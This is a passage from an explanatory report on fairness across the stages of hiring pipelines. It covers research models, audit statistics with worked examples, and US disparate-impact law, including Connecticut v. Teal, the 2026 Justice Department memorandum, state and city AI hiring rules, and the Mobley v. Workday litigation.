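| Job without an internship | 42% | 34% | 40.4% |

In this example, a planner who wants the highest average would help people who already have an internship, while a planner who wants to help the worse-off group would help people without an internship. Both would act at the last step. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that late changes can cost more. If raising the chance of a job cost more than twice as much as raising the chance of an internship, the planner would do more for B by offering its members internships.

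Helping the worst-off group lowers the average reward only slightly in this example, but the loss can be much larger. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that with a small budget, the highest possible average reward can be about w times the average under the fairer goal, where w is the number of starting positions. This happens when almost everyone starts in one position and the fairer goal requires spreading the money over many tiny groups. The difference disappears when the budget is large enough to give everyone the best outcome.

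The planner can efficiently find a nearly optimal plan if each layer has few positions. With many positions, even getting within a constant factor of the best result for the worst-off group is computationally intractable in general. A single employer also controls only the last layers. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give the example of computer science departments, whose mostly male faculties seem hard to change through hiring alone.

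### What the employer has to know

The methods that promise the most also need the most information.

| Method | What it needs, besides group membership |
|---|---|
| Parity at the screen | The number of people from each group who apply and pass |
| Opportunity Ratio policy of Blum and colleagues | The chance that a qualified person in each group passes each test |
| Linear program of Emelianov and colleagues | How often each combination of features occurs across all stages, and how likely people with it are to be qualified |
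| *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* | The range of values each candidate might have, with probabilities, and the cost of each interview |
| Budget plan of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues | Every chance of moving between positions, and the cost of changing it |

Employers seldom have even the information in the second row because of the selective labels problem. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) proposes fairness measures for successive stages of hiring. It calculates equal opportunity over the candidates who are "deemed qualified", so the result depends on who makes that judgement.

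Interviewing a random sample of applicants would provide the pass rates, but it would be expensive. To estimate a pass rate of about 80% with a standard error of five percentage points, an employer needs 64 qualified people from each group. If one applicant in ten is qualified, finding them takes about 640 interviews per group. A vendor that sells the same test to many employers could spread this cost among them, but only if they agree on what "qualified" means and share their results.

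Group membership is often missing too, as in the pymetrics data, and the law may limit how an employer uses it. Parity at the screen is therefore the most practical requirement, but the certificate example shows that it can waste interviews and leave qualified people with unequal chances.

### The objection to fairness only at the end

Emelianov and colleagues warn that a selection can be fair at the end but highly unfair at intermediate stages. In the certificate example, 40 people from B are interviewed but not hired, while every interviewee from A is hired. People in A without a certificate have no chance of an interview, but equally unqualified people in B have a 50% chance. Interviews take time and raise hopes, but can also provide useful practice, so unequal interview rates matter even if the hires are balanced.

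The arrangement is also fragile, because it depends on the later stage following exactly the rule that the earlier stage was designed around. If the manager hired a third of the interviewees from each group, thinking this was fair, B would get about 17 of the 20 jobs.

A defender of end-to-end fairness can reply that applicants mainly want the job, and that equal interview rates would leave qualified people in B with a lower chance of getting it. This reply is convincing when the screen is less informative about one group. It is much weaker when an employer interviews people it does not intend to hire, or rejects good applicants from one group early and compensates by favoring that group's remaining applicants later.

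A compromise is to require end-to-end fairness and also limit the gap in interview rates at the screen. In the certificate example, each ten percentage points of gap allowed adds one qualified person to the 20 hires, up to a gap of 40 points. In Emelianov and colleagues' experiments, most cases had either a small loss in selection quality or a small violation, so a fairly strict limit would often reduce quality only slightly. It would also give a vendor that runs only the screen a standard it could meet without controlling the manager's decisions.

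## How can a whole pipeline be audited, and what does the law require?

In a full audit, the auditor counts each group's candidates at every stage, calculates impact ratios for each stage and for the whole pipeline, and checks whether the employer rejected suitable people. US law requires much less and concentrates on single stages. An employer can't excuse an unfair test by pointing to a fair final result, but applicants will find it hard to challenge an unfair final result in court if no single stage clearly caused it. Since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from such cases, which leaves enforcement mostly to states, cities and private lawsuits.

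### The steps of an audit

1. List every point at which a candidate can drop out, and who or what decides there. Include simple automatic rules.
2. For each position, count how many people from each group reach each stage and how many pass it. Count withdrawals separately from rejections, and note how many people have not stated their group.
3. Calculate each stage's impact ratio from the people who reached it, and the end-to-end ratio from everyone who applied.
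4. Test whether each gap is too large to put down to chance.
5. Compare people who are equally qualified for the job, with one definition of "qualified" for all the stages.
6. Let a small random sample of rejected candidates continue, and track how they do.
7. Repeat the audit after any change to a stage.

When an employer changes the screen, it also needs new figures for the interview and offer stages, because different people now reach them. Updating a language model counts as a change, as the results of Gao and colleagues show.

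#### One position over a year

Suppose an employer records these figures for one position:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the screen | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 344 of 800 (43%) | 0.86 | 3.1 |
| Pass the interview | 150 of 600 (25%) | 75 of 344 (21.8%) | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| Get the job | 30 of 150 (20%) | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Whole pipeline | 30 of 1,200 (2.5%) | 13 of 800 (1.6%) | 0.65 | 1.3 |

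The whole pipeline fails the four-fifths rule even though every stage satisfies it. But z for the whole pipeline is below 1.96, so the auditor can't rule out chance. Three more hires from B would have raised the ratio to 0.80.

An approximate 95% confidence interval for the end-to-end ratio r is

r × exp(±1.96 √[1/h_A + 1/h_B − 1/n_A − 1/n_B]),

where h is the number of people hired from a group and n the number who applied. Here the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.24, so the data fit anything from a severe disadvantage for B to a modest advantage. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small numbers of hires, and extra applicants would hardly reduce it.

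If the same rates continued for three years, z would reach 2.3 and the interval would narrow to between 0.45 and 0.94. But if the true hiring rates matched those in the table, three years of data would give a significant result only about 63% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about four and a half years and 190 hires, and the employer would probably have changed one of the stages by then.

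A quicker way to get more data is to add up shortfalls across positions. Group B made up 40% of the applicants in the table, so its proportional share of the 43 hires would have been 17.2 people. The employer hired 13 from Group B, a shortfall of 4.2. Ten positions like this one would have a combined shortfall of 42 and a z of about 4.2. This method compares applicants only with others who applied for the same job, so it avoids the error of pooling jobs with different selection rates. Gaps in opposite directions can still cancel, so the auditor should also report each position separately.

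Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit false alarms across many positions. The auditor ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i/m. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and flags that test and every test with a smaller p-value. With 100 positions, a single unusual gap is flagged only if its p-value is 0.0005 or less, but ten unusual gaps are all flagged if each has a p-value of 0.005 or less.

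#### Suitable people whom the screen rejected

Pass rates alone can't show whether a screen treats able people equally. Matched applications and trained actors can reveal direct discrimination but would miss the problem of the polished CVs.

The random sample can also detect this, because it supplies some of the outcomes that are missing when labels are selective. Suppose the employer interviews a random 200 of the 1,056 people the screen rejected in the example, 114 from A and 86 from B. Eleven of the people from A and 17 of the people from B pass the interview.

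At these rates, about 10% and 20%, the screen turned away about 58 people in A and 90 in B who would have passed the interview. Adding the 150 and 75 who passed both stages, the screen let through 72% of the people in A who could pass the interview and 45% of those in B. The ratio of 0.63 is much worse than the 0.86 calculated from the pass rates. The difference between the two samples is only just significant (z is about 2.0), so the sample could not usefully be much smaller. Even at this size, it would add about a fifth to the employer's interviews.

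The interviewers shouldn't know which candidates come from the sample, and the auditor should leave these candidates out of the impact ratios. Drawing the sample from all rejected candidates, instead of taking a fixed number from each group, also avoids choosing people by race or sex. The estimate still relies on the interview to determine who is qualified, so a biased interview would distort it. Tracking how the sampled candidates later perform on the job would help, but 28 successful interviews would lead to only about five hires.

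### A fair total does not excuse an unfair stage

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, the US Supreme Court has interpreted it to cover disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without a sufficient business reason. An applicant who claims disparate impact doesn't need to prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

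For a pipeline, the leading case is the Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal*, decided in 1982. Connecticut's welfare department used a written exam as the first hurdle for becoming a permanent supervisor. Those who passed were then assessed on seniority, work performance, recommendations and apparently race. The Cato Institute gives the rates at which candidates failed the exam and got the job, from which we can calculate the others:

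| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the exam | 54% | 80% | 0.68 |
| Getting the job, out of those who passed | 42% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Getting the job, out of all candidates | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

The department argued that its final result, the "bottom line", did not disadvantage Black candidates. Most federal courts that had considered this defence had accepted it. The Supreme Court rejected it by five votes to four, holding that a fair bottom line does not prevent candidates from bringing a claim over the exam or give the employer a defence. The Court relied on the wording of Title VII, which protects "any individual" from losing employment opportunities because of race. The department's later choice of other Black candidates did not help those who had failed the exam.

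The decision limits the use of end-to-end fairness as a legal standard. An employer that uses a biased screen, then compensates at the last stage so that its hires are balanced, can still face a claim over the screen. It would then have to show that the screen was related to the job.

### When every stage passes and the total fails

The converse case, shown in the audit table, is harder for applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission addressed it in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines require an employer whose total selection process has an adverse impact to find out which part causes it and show that the procedure is valid. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel,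 describes and criticizes the Guidelines.

The employer can show validity in three ways:

- Criterion-related validity means that data show a correlation between the results of the procedure and performance at work.
- Content validity means that the procedure tests a representative part of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validity means that the procedure measures a characteristic that matters for the job.

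The selective labels problem makes the first difficult to prove for a screen.

An applicant who sues under Title VII faces a stricter requirement than the Guidelines impose. A claim that goes to trial has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
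3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

No single practice in the audit table accounts for the gap. Removing the disparity at any one stage would raise the end-to-end ratio from 0.65 to only about 0.75. The applicant's best target is the screen, because the gap there is very unlikely to be due to chance. The employer could respond that the screen's ratio of 0.86 satisfies the four-fifths rule, but that is only a rule of thumb.

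Title VII has an exception that lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice when nobody can separate its parts for analysis. The exception probably wouldn't help a plaintiff here, because the employer has counts for every stage. An employer with worse records would be easier to challenge over the combined result of its stages.

The Office of Legal Counsel defends the requirement to name a practice by arguing that an employer can't justify its conduct without knowing which part is in question. The argument is reasonable, but the requirement puts the burden on the side with less information. An applicant usually knows only that the employer turned them down, while the employer and its vendor hold the records of each stage.

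### Federal enforcement since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told agencies to make this enforcement a low priority. The law firm Jackson Lewis says the EEOC has moved away from these cases and halted investigations.

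The Office of Legal Counsel went further in its memorandum of 9 June 2026, calling the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. It argued mainly that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cited *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which a fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court found that the department lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable, so discarding them was unlawful discrimination.

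This objection affects how an employer may use an audit. The Office argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer could probably replace a screen because a random sample showed it rejected able people, but not simply because its impact ratio was too low. Shortlists that reserve places by race would be unlawful.

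The Office also wants to make claims harder to win. It would presume that tests and background checks are related to the job, and employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to show from the start that the practice they name, and nothing else, caused the gap. That would make small gaps spread over several stages almost impossible to challenge.

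NWLC (2026), a US women's rights group, responds that the threat of disparate-impact claims has led employers to choose their selection criteria more thoughtfully and rigorously. Both effects are plausible, because an employer worried about liability can either validate its test or adjust its results by group, though adjusting the results is usually cheaper.

A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out that the memorandum doesn't change the statute, and applicants can still sue. The Office still accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and the memorandum doesn't address age discrimination, which falls under a different law.

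The Guidelines still appear to be in force as of early December 2026, but probably not for long. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the Guidelines' interpretive parts in January 2027, without affecting how other agencies use them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending employers' reports on the make-up of their workforce, which would remove one outside check on final hiring.

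### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known audit requirement. An employer that uses an automated tool for employment decisions must have the tool independently audited for bias every year and notify candidates in advance. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. According to Mills, the penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

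The law has two weaknesses as a check on a whole pipeline. It applies to automated tools, so an employer can comply without calculating its ratios for interviews or offers. In the audit table, an audit of the screen alone would report a ratio of 0.86 and miss the ratio of 0.65 for the whole pipeline. The city's guidance also appears to allow the kind of pooling that hid adverse impact in the pymetrics records.

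Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". Mills reports that officials had misrouted complaints and reviewed the published audits only superficially. The city agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

Several states regulate the outcome instead of requiring an audit:

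- Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect.
- Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using an automated tool as a defence against a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. From October 2027, employers must also disclose what a tool is for and what kinds of data it uses.
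- Colorado passed an AI law covering hiring in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026.

Connecticut's law covers tools whose score, rank or recommendation is a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning that it meaningfully alters the outcome. The experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues on biased recommendations suggests that an employer will often have a weak case if it argues that its screen isn't covered because managers are free to ignore it.

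Bommasani and colleagues list Local Law 144 and the EU AI Act of 2024 as examples of the growing regulation of algorithmic hiring. They recommend more transparency and new ways for independent researchers to obtain data. Their own study was possible only because pymetrics agreed to share its records.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a vendor can be liable for one stage of other companies' hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 without success, and that its AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He also alleges that some of the tools integrate pymetrics. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

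A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself. If one application in 20 leads to an interview, as in the Irish survey, and the decisions are independent, about 0.6% of people who apply for 100 jobs will get no interviews. With many millions of applicants, that could be a large number of people. Mobley's case therefore depends on showing that the tools treat groups differently.

#### Liability for a single stage

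In July 2024 the federal trial court for northern California let the case proceed on the claim that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. Its Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification (2025) quotes the reasoning. According to the complaint, employers delegate traditional hiring tasks, including rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools. If so, the software takes part in the decision instead of merely applying the employer's criteria, and helps decide who gets a "foot in the door".

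The order of 16 May 2025 let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age claim. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Judge Rita Lin replied that this contradicted the complaint and Workday's own description of its tools. One of these tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

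Workday also argued that employers use the tools differently and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin found that these differences didn't prevent a joint claim at this early point in the case, because the alleged injury was having to compete "on unequal footing". As in *Teal*, the injury occurs at the stage itself, regardless of who gets the job. The group could be very large. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports Workday's own figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period.

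#### The 2026 rulings

On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney–client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. A vendor can therefore audit its tools thoroughly and keep the findings from the people the tools affect. A law that gives employers credit for testing, as Connecticut's may, provides some incentive to disclose the findings.

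The main ruling on the vendor's role came on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf. If the applicants prove their allegations, Workday could be liable for the screen without a finding against the employer that made the final choice.

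Lin also accepted that the law can cover applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. One plaintiff can pursue a disability claim that the tools screen people out using signs of illness, such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

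#### The next hearing

The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that the employers' own staff decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age because the data contained no ages.

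Workday also compares 112 employers that used a disputed feature with nearly 500 that didn't, and says the plaintiffs reported the same results from both groups: rejection or silence. This comparison is too crude to show much. If 95% of applications failed without the feature and 97% failed with it, the feature would have cut applicants' chances by 40%, but nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence from both groups. Counts of how many older and younger applicants passed each screen would be far more informative, but someone would first have to record the applicants' ages.
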